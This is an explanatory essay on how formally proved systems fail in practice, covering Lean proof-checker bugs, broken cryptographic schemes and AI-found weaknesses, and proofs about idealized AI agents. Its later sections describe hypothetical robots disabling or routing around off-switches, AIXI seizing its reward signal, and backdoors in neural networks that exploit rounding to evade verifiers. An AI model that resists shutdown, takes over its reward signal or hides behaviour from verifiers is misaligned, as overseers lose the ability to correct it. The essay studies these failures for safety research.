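- Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on, adds 24 bytes to the size of each array it creates. For a requested size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program write far more.

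The test is better evidence of Lean's value than of the theorem's. Lean's language rules already prevent most memory errors, and the round-trip theorem would hold even for a pair of functions that left the data unchanged. Fuzzers that look for crashes would also miss most wrong outputs. Still, the result matches an earlier one for CompCert, a verified C compiler. In 2011, researchers found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

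Three months later the proof checker itself failed. Someone published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every proof, and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted it. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program running during the check could get the kernel to accept any theorem. Nanoda didn't have this bug but had another, which an attacker could exploit at the same time. In September Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented another flaw, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

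Someone had to construct the false Collatz proof deliberately, so these bugs cast little doubt on proofs that people wrote in good faith. They matter more when a person or AI writing a proof only wants the checker to accept it.

### Did the bugs disappear or move?

The bugs mostly disappeared. If verification had only moved them outside the verified code, HACL*'s developers should have had to fix far more than they did. Verification also finds errors directly. It led to the discovery of KyberSlash, and Particle.news' *Apple Publishes Post‑Quantum Crypto Code and Formal Proofs* (2026) reports that Apple's proofs exposed a missing step in an early version of its ML-DSA code that ordinary tests had not caught.

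But the proofs don't protect code outside the boundary. Cryspen's Bertie, a TLS 1.3 program, is the clearest case. Researchers had proved security properties of its handshake, but Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) found that the client never checked who had issued a certificate or which website it named. Anyone could therefore impersonate any server with a certificate they had made themselves.

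AI is making it cheaper to extend how much is verified. HACL* took three researchers and four doctoral students years of work. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that was given the specifications and wrote proofs for existing code in 11.4 hours for $467, although the proofs don't cover the versions that use special processor instructions. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of Signal's unmodified machine code, so their result doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. The proofs are 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions.

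People still have to get those 26,000 lines right. The wrong constant in libcrux's specification went unnoticed for 18 months. Running the proof would have exposed it, because the Rust code was correct and so didn't match the specification. That safeguard is weaker if one AI system writes both the specification and the code, since it may make the same mistake in both. Language models wrote both for Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library, and its developers say people must review the specifications by hand. Running a specification against official test vectors is another check, and would have caught the wrong constant in libcrux.

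## How often has the mathematics failed instead?

Machine-checked proofs can show that code matches its specification, but they don't help if the hard problem behind the specification turns out to be easy. Most attackers have not tried to solve the hard problem. As Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, put it, "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated." This describes most known attacks on deployed systems well, but it is a much poorer guide to how often hard problems turn out to be easier than expected.

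### Where the maxim comes from

Shamir put it this way in his Turing Award lecture in June 2003, but he had held the view for years. In *Notes on Crypto '95 invited talks by R. Morris and A. Shamir*, Gillogly and Syverson (1995) record from memory his advice that "even bad crypto is usually the strong part of the system".

*RSA founders give perspective on cryptography* (Kabay, 2004) reports that Shamir, in the 2003 lecture, said he knew of no major security failure in which attackers had relied on heavy cryptanalysis, meaning a mathematical attack on the cryptography itself. He also cited American wiretaps from 2002. Federal investigators met no encryption, and state and local investigators met it in 16 of about 1,300 cases and got their evidence anyway. The wiretap figures are weak support, because they mainly show that few suspects used encryption.

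Later counts of library bugs and developers' mistakes fit the maxim better. But vulnerability databases list flaws in products, so a new method of factoring would hardly show up in them. Attackers also take the easiest route. If they can recover the plaintext from an error message, they don't need to factor anything, whether factoring would cost ten million dollars or take longer than the age of the universe. And anyone who secretly breaks a widely used algorithm has good reason not to disclose it.

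Some attackers have used cryptanalysis. In 2001 Shamir, Scott Fluhrer and Itsik Mantin found a weakness in the cipher RC4 that exposed the keys of WEP, the first encryption standard for Wi-Fi. A few years later, thieves stole the details of at least 45 million payment cards from the American retailer TJX, probably after getting in through a WEP network. In 2012 researchers found that Flame, a spying program, spread through fake Windows updates. Its makers had forged a Microsoft certificate by exploiting MD5, a hash function that cryptographers had publicly broken in 2004. In both cases the weakness was public years before the attack, so replacing the old algorithm promptly would have prevented the attack.

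### How often new designs fail

Algorithms in wide use are the survivors of a long selection process. To see how often the mathematics fails, it helps to count the designs that didn't survive. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, did this for the 69 designs that entered NIST's post-quantum competition in 2017. He counted a design as broken if someone had shown that its smallest proposed version was easier to break than AES-128. By November 2023:

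- 33 of the 69 designs (48%) were broken.
- Of the 48 that survived the first round of review, 12 (25%) were broken later.
- Of the 28 that NIST selected for the second round, 10 (36%) were broken later.

NIST's selections therefore did worse than the surviving designs it passed over, of which only two in 20 were broken, possibly because cryptanalysts concentrated on the selected designs. The breaks also varied in severity. Researchers had demonstrated attacks on four of the ten broken selections, while attacks on the other six would take an estimated 2⁷⁰ to 2⁹⁷ operations. Kyber and Dilithium were not among the ten.

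### SIKE

SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, was one of the four. It uses isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another. Each side's secret is a path of many small isogenies from a public curve, and its public key includes the curve where the path ends. Experts still believe that finding a path between two curves is hard in general. But to arrive at the same key, each side must also publish where its secret map sends certain points. SIKE's security proof therefore had to assume that the path stays hard to find even given this information.

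In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed that it doesn't. Their attack uses a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997:

1. The attacker guesses the first small piece of the secret path.
2. They use the guess and the published points to construct a map from a pair of curves to a two-dimensional object.
3. If the guess is right, this object splits into two curves, as Kani's theorem predicts. If it is wrong, the object almost certainly doesn't split.
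4. The attacker keeps the right guess and moves on to the next piece.

As with a padding oracle, the attacker can check each small guess separately, but doesn't need a server to answer queries. The attack broke the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) gives times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the larger versions. The earlier Hertzbleed attack on SIKE took longer and needed a live server.

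NIST had moved SIKE into the fourth round of its competition only weeks before Castryck and Decru's paper broke it. The basic design was 11 years old, and Dustin Moody of NIST told IQT News that nobody had seen any weaknesses in it until then. NIST's website now carries a statement from SIKE's designers that people should not use it. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with an ordinary elliptic-curve exchange, so breaking SIKE alone didn't expose that traffic.

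### HAWK and seven-round AES

HAWK was a candidate in a later NIST competition for signature schemes. It is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The signer starts with a simple lattice and disguises it with a secret transformation, and an attacker who can undo the disguise can forge signatures. A symmetry of a lattice is a transformation that leaves it looking the same, as a quarter turn does to a square grid. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had proved that undoing the disguise would become much easier if an attacker could find an additional symmetry, but they didn't know of a way to find one in HAWK.

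In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found one. The model worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert on lattices. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, prove that the symmetry reduces the attack to finding short vectors in a lattice of about half the size. The cost of that search grows exponentially with the lattice's dimension, so the savings are large:

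| Version | Purpose | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Practice target for cryptanalysts | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | Proposed for use | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | Proposed for use | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The figures for the two larger versions count logic gates, so they aren't directly comparable with those for HAWK-256. Anthropic describes this as halving the effective key size, though the exponents in the table fall by only 28% to 41%. The Hacker News (2026) reports that recovering a HAWK-256 key should take about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The attacker can then sign any message, so anyone can check that the attack works.

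No deployed system used HAWK, and attacking the two versions proposed for use would still take far too much computation to be practical. But HAWK-512 no longer meets NIST's minimum, which is the computation needed to search for an AES-128 key, or about 2¹⁴³ gates. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, because doubling the size of its keys would have made it too inefficient to compete. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK co-designer Léo Ducas said that the attack showed a weakness in HAWK's specific design, not in the underlying mathematics. He also said that a human researcher reached similar results later the same week.

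Anthropic's second result concerned AES-128, which scrambles each block in ten rounds. Cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. The best attack on seven rounds precomputes a large table of possible values in the middle of the cipher, then works backwards from the ciphertext and looks for a match. One stage had to try 256 possibilities and look up each one. Mythos Preview found a "fingerprint" that is the same for all 256, so a single lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but together with other improvements it made the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

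The attack on seven-round AES-128 is still far from practical. The attacker needs the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen blocks under one key, which would take more than a million billion years at a billion blocks per second. The full cipher also has three more rounds. Nobody can run the whole attack, so Anthropic estimated its speed from tests of the parts. The model found the method in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it.

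On his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green considers the HAWK result much more important. He expects public-key cryptography to be more vulnerable to this kind of research than ciphers such as AES. A cipher's designer can make it as messy as they like, but public-key schemes need a mathematical structure with a trapdoor for the owner of the private key. People have found only a few such structures, and an attacker may be able to exploit them too.

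### Why a false assumption is different

A patch can usually fix an implementation gap. Usage gaps and model gaps can be harder to close, but they typically affect particular products, modes or settings. When an assumption fails, the proof no longer supports the security of any implementation. PostQuantum, a website about quantum security, points out that every correct implementation inherits a flaw in the specification, and that no software patch can remove it. Users have to switch to another algorithm, which doesn't protect messages an eavesdropper has already recorded.

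A failed assumption doesn't always lead to an attack. Bernstein's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, gives the example of ring-LWE, a problem behind several lattice schemes. A 2012 paper claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for it, on the assumption that certain problems about "ideal" lattices are hard. Later attacks weakened ideal lattices so much that, according to Bernstein, no expert would now rely on them. Ring-LWE may still be strong, but that proof is no longer a good reason to think so.

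Assumptions can also weaken gradually. Bernstein recalls a 2010 proposal to use 256-dimensional lattices, which would supposedly take 2¹⁵⁰ operations to break. Many later papers each lowered that estimate a little, and designers have since moved to much larger lattices. Bernstein has designed rival schemes and campaigns against relying on lattices alone, but the increase in size is documented.

### The December 2026 disclosures

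SIKE and HAWK failed before anyone depended on them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses "in the underlying mathematics" of some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, but named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat. Both companies nevertheless plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

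*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, supported the companies' claim, calling the discovery new and valid. His agency, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had briefed, said the discovery concerns algorithms now in use. Reports from 6 December still don't identify the algorithms.

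The recommended remedy, moving to post-quantum cryptography, replaces RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve schemes but leaves ciphers such as AES in place, so the weaknesses are probably in the older public-key schemes. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had also been briefed, advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. His advice is a precaution and doesn't confirm which algorithms are affected.

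It is also unclear how serious the weaknesses are, since a "weakness" could be anything from a modest speed-up to a practical break. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" on 2 December, but said in a joint statement with two other agencies that day that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if an attack were possible but very expensive.

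The post-quantum standards have also had a smaller setback. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that could, in theory, solve the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than any other known method, but only for lattices far larger than those in use. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that a review group of cryptographers estimated the number of operations needed to attack real keys, and that this number has at least 302 digits. The review group expects the attack to improve, and Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the long-term hardness of these lattice problems. The joint statement describes the December weaknesses as unrelated.

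### How much of the maxim survives?

The maxim still describes how attackers usually get in. Nobody has publicly reported an attack that used the December weaknesses. Bernstein (2026) estimated in June that, even years after the first quantum attack, there would be many more ML-DSA keys breakable through software bugs than older keys broken by quantum computers. That estimate didn't consider AI systems finding new mathematical attacks on the older schemes.

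The maxim never implied that the mathematics was safe. In slides that Financial Cryptography's *Turing Lecture by Adi Shamir* (2004) reproduces, Shamir warned that a "provably secure" system can rest on false assumptions, and predicted that attackers would succeed against some public-key schemes within a few years. He helped fulfil that prediction in 2007, when he and three colleagues broke SFLASH, a signature scheme that a European project had recommended four years earlier. PostQuantum reports that they could forge a signature in about a second, after a few minutes of preparation. The December findings count more heavily against the version of the maxim that Threatpost's *‘Fully Secure Systems Don’t Exist’* attributed to Shamir in 2015, that cryptography won't be broken at all.

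They also weaken the maxim as a guide to where defenders should focus. Attackers bypass cryptography because that takes less effort than breaking it, and AI is reducing the effort needed for mathematical attacks. AI is also making bugs easier to find, so bypassing may remain more common. But the risk also depends on how much software each attack affects. A practical attack on elliptic curves would affect almost every library, while a bug like Heartbleed affects only one.

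Bernstein recommends combining a post-quantum scheme with an elliptic-curve one, so that an attacker has to break both. This guards against a failure of the newer mathematics and many bugs in the newer code. But if the December weaknesses allow practical attacks on elliptic curves, the combination will be only as strong as its post-quantum half.

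## Does the same gap undermine proofs about idealized AI agents?

Attackers have mostly beaten proven cryptography where the running system differed from the model in the proof. Some AI safety researchers also prove theorems about mathematical models of AI systems, called idealized agents. One example is a perfect expected-utility maximizer, which always takes the action with the highest average payoff according to its own beliefs. Nobody has built such a maximizer. The AI systems people use are neural networks, which get their behavior from training.

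### The argument and its two conclusions

Cryptography's record suggests the following argument:

1. A proof covers a model of a system, and nothing that the model leaves out.
2. Cryptographers use fairly simple models, and programmers write code to match the proved scheme. Deployed systems have still failed where they differed from the model.
3. Models of AI agents leave out more, and nobody writes a trained network to match the model.
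4. Guarantees proved about idealized agents will therefore carry over poorly to trained networks.

This argument is a reconstruction, since no single author seems to state all of it. The closest version is *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, a 2013 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which then worked mainly on mathematical foundations for safe AI. It lists ways in which "provably secure" encryption can fail, including side channels and errors in the proofs themselves. In 2007, for example, cryptographers published a signature scheme with a four-page proof. Two years later, others broke it easily because the proof contained an unnoticed mistake. The post applies the same reasoning to AI but doesn't discuss neural networks, so it doesn't reach the third premise.

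"Carry over poorly" can mean two things. The weaker meaning is that these guarantees hold for a network only if it meets the theorem's conditions, and someone has to show that it does. This follows from the first premise alone. *Security proofs prove non-failproof* (Gutmann, 2017) makes the point more bluntly. Designers prove their system secure in a model they chose, and attackers get in by means the model doesn't cover.

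A theorem about idealized agents is of little use for trained networks only if the conditions that the networks fail to meet matter to the result and if the theorem isn't useful in some other way, such as by showing engineers what to build.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, the robot tries to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

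Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a human who always decides correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the harmful action.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost certain the action is good.

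Now suppose the robot expects the human to make the wrong decision with probability x. The human then allows a good action with probability 1 − x and a bad one with probability x, so deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − x) × 10 − 0.4 × x × 10 = 6 − 10x.

Deferring is worth more than 2 only when x is below 0.4. If the human decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 1, so the robot does better by disabling the switch.

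The more confident a robot is, the more reliable the human must be for deferring to be the better choice. If the robot puts the chance that the action is good at 95%, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10x, where x is the chance that the human errs. Deferring is therefore better only while x is below 0.05. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the human must err less often than the robot expects its own plan to be harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is wrongly confident will treat a competent adult the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also find that a robot overseen by an imperfect human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

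The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If the robot could find out the action's true value some other way, it could disable the switch, check the value, and act only if the action was good. That would be worth 6, which is more than the robot would get by deferring to any human who ever makes a mistake.

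*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) identifies further conditions for the robot to defer. The robot defers because it values the information in the human's decision, and a classic theorem shows that free information never makes an expected-utility maximizer foreseeably worse off. But the theorem assumes the agent is certain that it will update its beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and if the agent has any chance of updating wrongly, there are situations in which it should refuse information. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcome can also prefer not to learn, because evidence might mislead them. Engineers might well want an AI system to be cautious in this way, but the guarantee would then no longer hold.

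### A sign error

Human error weakens the off-switch result gradually. In the first example, the advantage of deferring shrinks from 4 to 0 as x rises from 0 to 0.4, so the model only needs to match reality approximately for the result to hold. However, a mistake in the robot's own code can remove the guarantee altogether.

In CIRL, the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a human's goals by observing the human. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows the risky action's actual value. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot values the bad outcome at +54 instead of −50.

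A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says, because it values both outcomes, 2 and 54, above 1. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and the outcome is bad, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, so the human would be better off without the robot. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the robot takes the human's order as evidence about which outcome to expect, and neither outcome gives it a reason to stop.

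Carey then makes the robot obey the button automatically. The human can now ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the robot can take a route that avoids the place where the button works, a faulty robot takes it, and the expected value is negative again even though the button never malfunctions.

Carey concludes that the theorems are no substitute for a working shutdown button. He recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and keeps working despite large errors elsewhere. The robot must also have no incentive to avoid or damage the module. This last requirement is the hard one because it concerns the rest of the robot, which verifying the module doesn't cover.

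### Agents outside their world

The best-known idealized agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed as a mathematical ideal of general intelligence. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and discards those that don't fit what it has seen. It halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so simpler explanations count for more. Then it picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions, AIXI provably does reasonably well in any environment that a program could generate, but no computer can run it, even in theory.

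Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they exist outside their environment. The agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations and rewards, and nothing else passes between the two. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. Cryptographers make a similar simplification when they assume an attacker can reach a cipher only through oracles. But a real AI system runs on a computer inside the world it acts on, where people can copy it, retrain it or tamper with its memory.

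AIXI's guarantee also requires the true environment to be among the programs it considers. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world and can't hold a complete description of it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this invalidates a number of theoretical guarantees. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of an environment that contains a second AIXI. No program can compute AIXI, so no program can generate that environment. The first AIXI therefore never considers the true environment, and the guarantee no longer applies.

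A theorem can hold without giving the designers what they wanted. According to Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, Hutter imagined that AIXI's designers would control its reward signal and so train it to do as they wished. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get even more reward by taking control of the signal itself. That would be consistent with the theorem, which is about how much reward AIXI gets and not whether it obeys its designers.

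Placing an agent inside its world can also change how it behaves. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and knows its own source code. It searches for proofs about what each choice would earn, takes the $5 if it can prove that this earns more, and otherwise takes the $10. It should obviously end up with $10, but given enough time to search, it takes the $5:

1. Consider the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".
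2. If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the $5.
3. The statement would then be true. The agent does get $5, and in logic an "if" whose condition is false counts as true, whatever follows it.
4. The agent can therefore prove that the statement is true if it is provable. By a result called Löb's theorem, this is enough to make the statement provable.

A useful theory of embedded agents may still be possible despite these problems. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that researchers usually assume, without proof, that the simplest embedded version of AIXI fails, and it reports both positive and negative results for that version.

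### Networks don't come from a specification

The gap between proof and system is harder to check in a language model than in cryptography. A reviewer can compare a cipher's code with its specification. A language model's developers write the training program and choose the network's structure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the network does. No line of code contains a belief about what the human wants or a rule for revising it, so a reviewer can't compare the code with the proof in the same way.

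Neth assumes for the sake of argument that AI agents follow rules such as maximizing expected utility, but he says that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. Nobody has shown that a trained network implements the robot in the off-switch game, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the network to defer. The network may still defer, perhaps because its training rewarded deference, but evidence for that has to come from testing.

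Researchers could instead try to prove things about the network itself. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of very small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. Even for this toy task, the computation needed to check a useful proof grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who favors formal proofs, gives a simple example of why networks are hard to bound. One basic method replaces each number with a range and works out the range of the result. If x lies between 0 and 1, this method puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Such overestimates can accumulate over the billions of operations in a large network. Better methods exist, but Omohundro doubts that bounding transformers is a fruitful approach.

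A third option is to prove theorems about the learning algorithm. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved that some algorithms can learn the best behavior even if people keep interrupting them. This approach is closer to how engineers build AI systems, but *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only particular algorithms and describes what they learn in the limit, well after any real system would have stopped learning.

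In another respect, the comparison may be too pessimistic about AI. A gap in a cipher's model is dangerous because attackers look for it. A gap in a model of an AI agent may do no harm unless someone exploits it or the system itself has a reason to, as Carey's faulty robot did when it avoided the button. A network that isn't working against its overseers may behave only in ways the model covers.

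### Is theory useful without a guarantee?

In 2013, MIRI held that proofs can't guarantee safety but give more confidence than people could otherwise have. It wrote of a safe self-improving AI, "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." Cryptography doesn't support a claim that strong. No proof reduces the security of AES to a well-known hard problem, and people trust it because cryptanalysts have tried for more than two decades to break it and failed.

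Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who studies the theory of learning agents, makes a more detailed case for theory in an interview with Will Petillo. She argues that experiments alone can't show how future systems will behave, because a trend may hold for years and then change abruptly. A good theory could say when to expect that. It wouldn't have to be fully proved, since cryptography also relies on conjectures with strong evidence behind them. Kosoy readily admits that nobody has a good mathematical theory of why deep learning works, and sees three ways around this:

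- Researchers may develop such a theory, or at least strong conjectures, and combine it with a theory of agents.
- They may invent new kinds of AI that they understand mathematically from the start.
- They may prove that a simple algorithm is safe and build practical systems by analogy with it.

The third route is the easiest to judge, because Kosoy's own example has a track record. Q-learning, a method for learning from rewards, keeps a table that estimates the value of every action in every situation. It provably finds the best behavior if it tries each one often enough. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, and the proof no longer applies. In 1995 Leemon Baird showed that the estimates in this kind of learning can grow without limit even with a much simpler replacement for the table. DeepMind nevertheless used deep Q-learning to train networks that played many Atari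 games well.

So the theory helped engineers decide what to build, even though its guarantee no longer held. That is a good reason to reject the strong conclusion about theory in general. But we think the conclusion is right when someone cites a theorem about an idealized agent as evidence that a particular network is safe. Engineers could also see from the score when deep Q-learning failed, whereas an unsafe system may look safe until it reaches a situation where safety matters.

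Kosoy's plan also needs time. She expected AI to take multiple decades to pose an existential risk, while MIRI turned to policy work because it thought too little time was left to develop the theory.

### Proving something other than the agent

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes an approach that doesn't rely on an idealized agent. Developers would supply a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification, or bound the probability that it doesn't. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this approach as a priority and says the guarantees could cover only some parts of a system.

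One way to do this is to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code that a tool can verify. *The Singapore Consensus* illustrates the limits of this approach with the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but couldn't write out how they recognise their own mother.

This proposal answers the third premise, because the proof would be about the real system. But the guarantee is relative to the world model, which can omit things just as a cryptographer's security model can. In SSH, cryptographers overlooked how a server reacts to part of a packet, even though the protocol had a written standard and public code. A model of a hospital or a power grid could omit far more.

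Omohundro takes this objection seriously. His example is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that neighbouring bits flip, which can expose cryptographic keys. The program exploits the electrical layer beneath the digital model without breaking any of the model's rules. Omohundro wants engineers to model that layer too, then have AI systems rewrite software so that it provably never produces the dangerous patterns of memory access. He also argues that the number of layers is finite, since physicists already know the laws that govern everything at ordinary energies.

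He may be right in principle, but knowing the laws doesn't make a chip's behavior easy to bound. Engineers understand transistors well but still can't reliably check whether a chip stays within the leakage limits that cryptographers' proofs assume.

For dangerous situations, Omohundro would have the AI system write a program with a proof that it is safe, and would reject any program without a valid proof. Nobody would then need to understand the AI system's network, but people would still have to write the right safety requirement, and the proof checker would have to reject false proofs from a system that may be trying to fool it. In 2026, the kernel of Lean, which checks proofs, accepted a false proof of the Collatz conjecture.

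*Provably safe systems* (2023), by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark, goes much further. It describes terrorists who use AI to design and release a virus, and argues that provably safe infrastructure could stop them at every stage. For example, a biochemical design system would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans. But nobody knows how to formally specify what makes a molecule safe for humans, so this proposal lacks even a specification to prove designs against.

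Other supporters of formal methods have more modest aims. They largely accept the strong conclusion for networks and regard attempts to prove the network itself correct as hopeless. They want to verify the software around it, such as the programs that confine an AI system or control access to its servers. They treat verification as one layer of defense among several, since the specification may not anticipate every attack. Carey's shutdown module fits this approach.

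### Would AI developers do better without proofs?

Cryptographic designs without proofs have often done worse than designs with them. OAEP, which had a proof, withstood the attack that defeated PKCS#1 v1.5, which had none. Similarly, SSH's counter mode had a proof and withstood the attack that defeated OpenSSH's unproven, home-made patch. These are individual cases rather than a systematic count, and designers who write proofs may simply be more careful. But they are evidence against giving up on proofs just because their guarantees are incomplete.

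*A perspective on AI safety* applies this lesson to current AI defenses, such as those that stop users from talking a model into breaking its rules. Many of these defenses look convincing until someone designs an attack specifically for them. The essay proposes that researchers state regularities observed in large models, such as how performance improves with size, as explicit assumptions. They would then define what an attacker can do, prove that a defense works if the assumptions hold, and have testers try to break the assumptions directly. If the defense failed, researchers would have a better chance of telling whether the algorithm or an assumption was at fault.

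Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of factoring in a similar way. But factoring is the same problem every year, so decades of failed attempts to do it efficiently are evidence that it is hard. A new AI model may not share the regularities of the last one, so researchers would have to retest their assumptions with every release.

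## What happened when AI guarantees were tested on running systems?

Researchers have also proved guarantees about AI systems that people can run, so others can test whether the guarantees hold in practice. Some guarantees concern the network itself, such as a proof that small changes to a picture can't change how a classifier labels it. Others concern ordinary software placed around a language model to limit what it can do. Tests have found failures in both kinds of guarantee, usually because the running system did something that a correct theorem didn't cover.

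### Robustness certificates and rounding

Someone can often fool an image classifier by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A robustness certificate rules this out for one image. For example, given a handwritten digit whose pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a program called a verifier might prove that the classifier gives the same answer for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1.

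Such proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round those numbers. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. Working from left to right, a computer gets 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ but 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. A network adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the software, the hardware and how many images it processes at once.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found images that neural networks misclassified despite certificates ruling this out. They trained small classifiers on handwritten digits and colour photographs, took 32 certified images of each kind, and darkened them until the certificate was only just valid. They searched each image's certified range for an image that the network misclassified, using five standard ways of computing the network's output.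 They found such an image in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

Darkening the images left the network almost no margin, whereas an ordinary certified image would usually have a margin much larger than the rounding error. CROWN, a more conservative verifier, certified none of the darkened digits, and Jia and Rinard could get a false certification from it only by designing the network themselves. In 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues also designed their own network, hiding a backdoor in it that exploited rounding inside the verifier.

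Many verifiers now account for their own rounding, so their bounds on a network's exact output are correct. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this isn't enough, because a deployed network doesn't compute the exact output. They proved that when a verifier adds numbers in one order, it can compute a range that excludes the result of adding them in another order.

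To test this, they took a digit classifier that was right 98.11% of the time and added backdoors that depended on sums like the one above. If the computer used an unexpected precision or order of addition, the network misclassified nearly every image. With the same software on the same graphics processor, one of these networks classified 98.11% of the test images correctly when it processed them in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

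The backdoor in that network was designed to be easy to find, and all ten verifier configurations caught it. Four caught a harder one. None caught the hardest one, or one that depended on whether the computer used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. The precision-dependent backdoor worked as designed, but the hardest one never became active in the eight environments the researchers tried, so the failure to catch it is weaker evidence against the verifiers.

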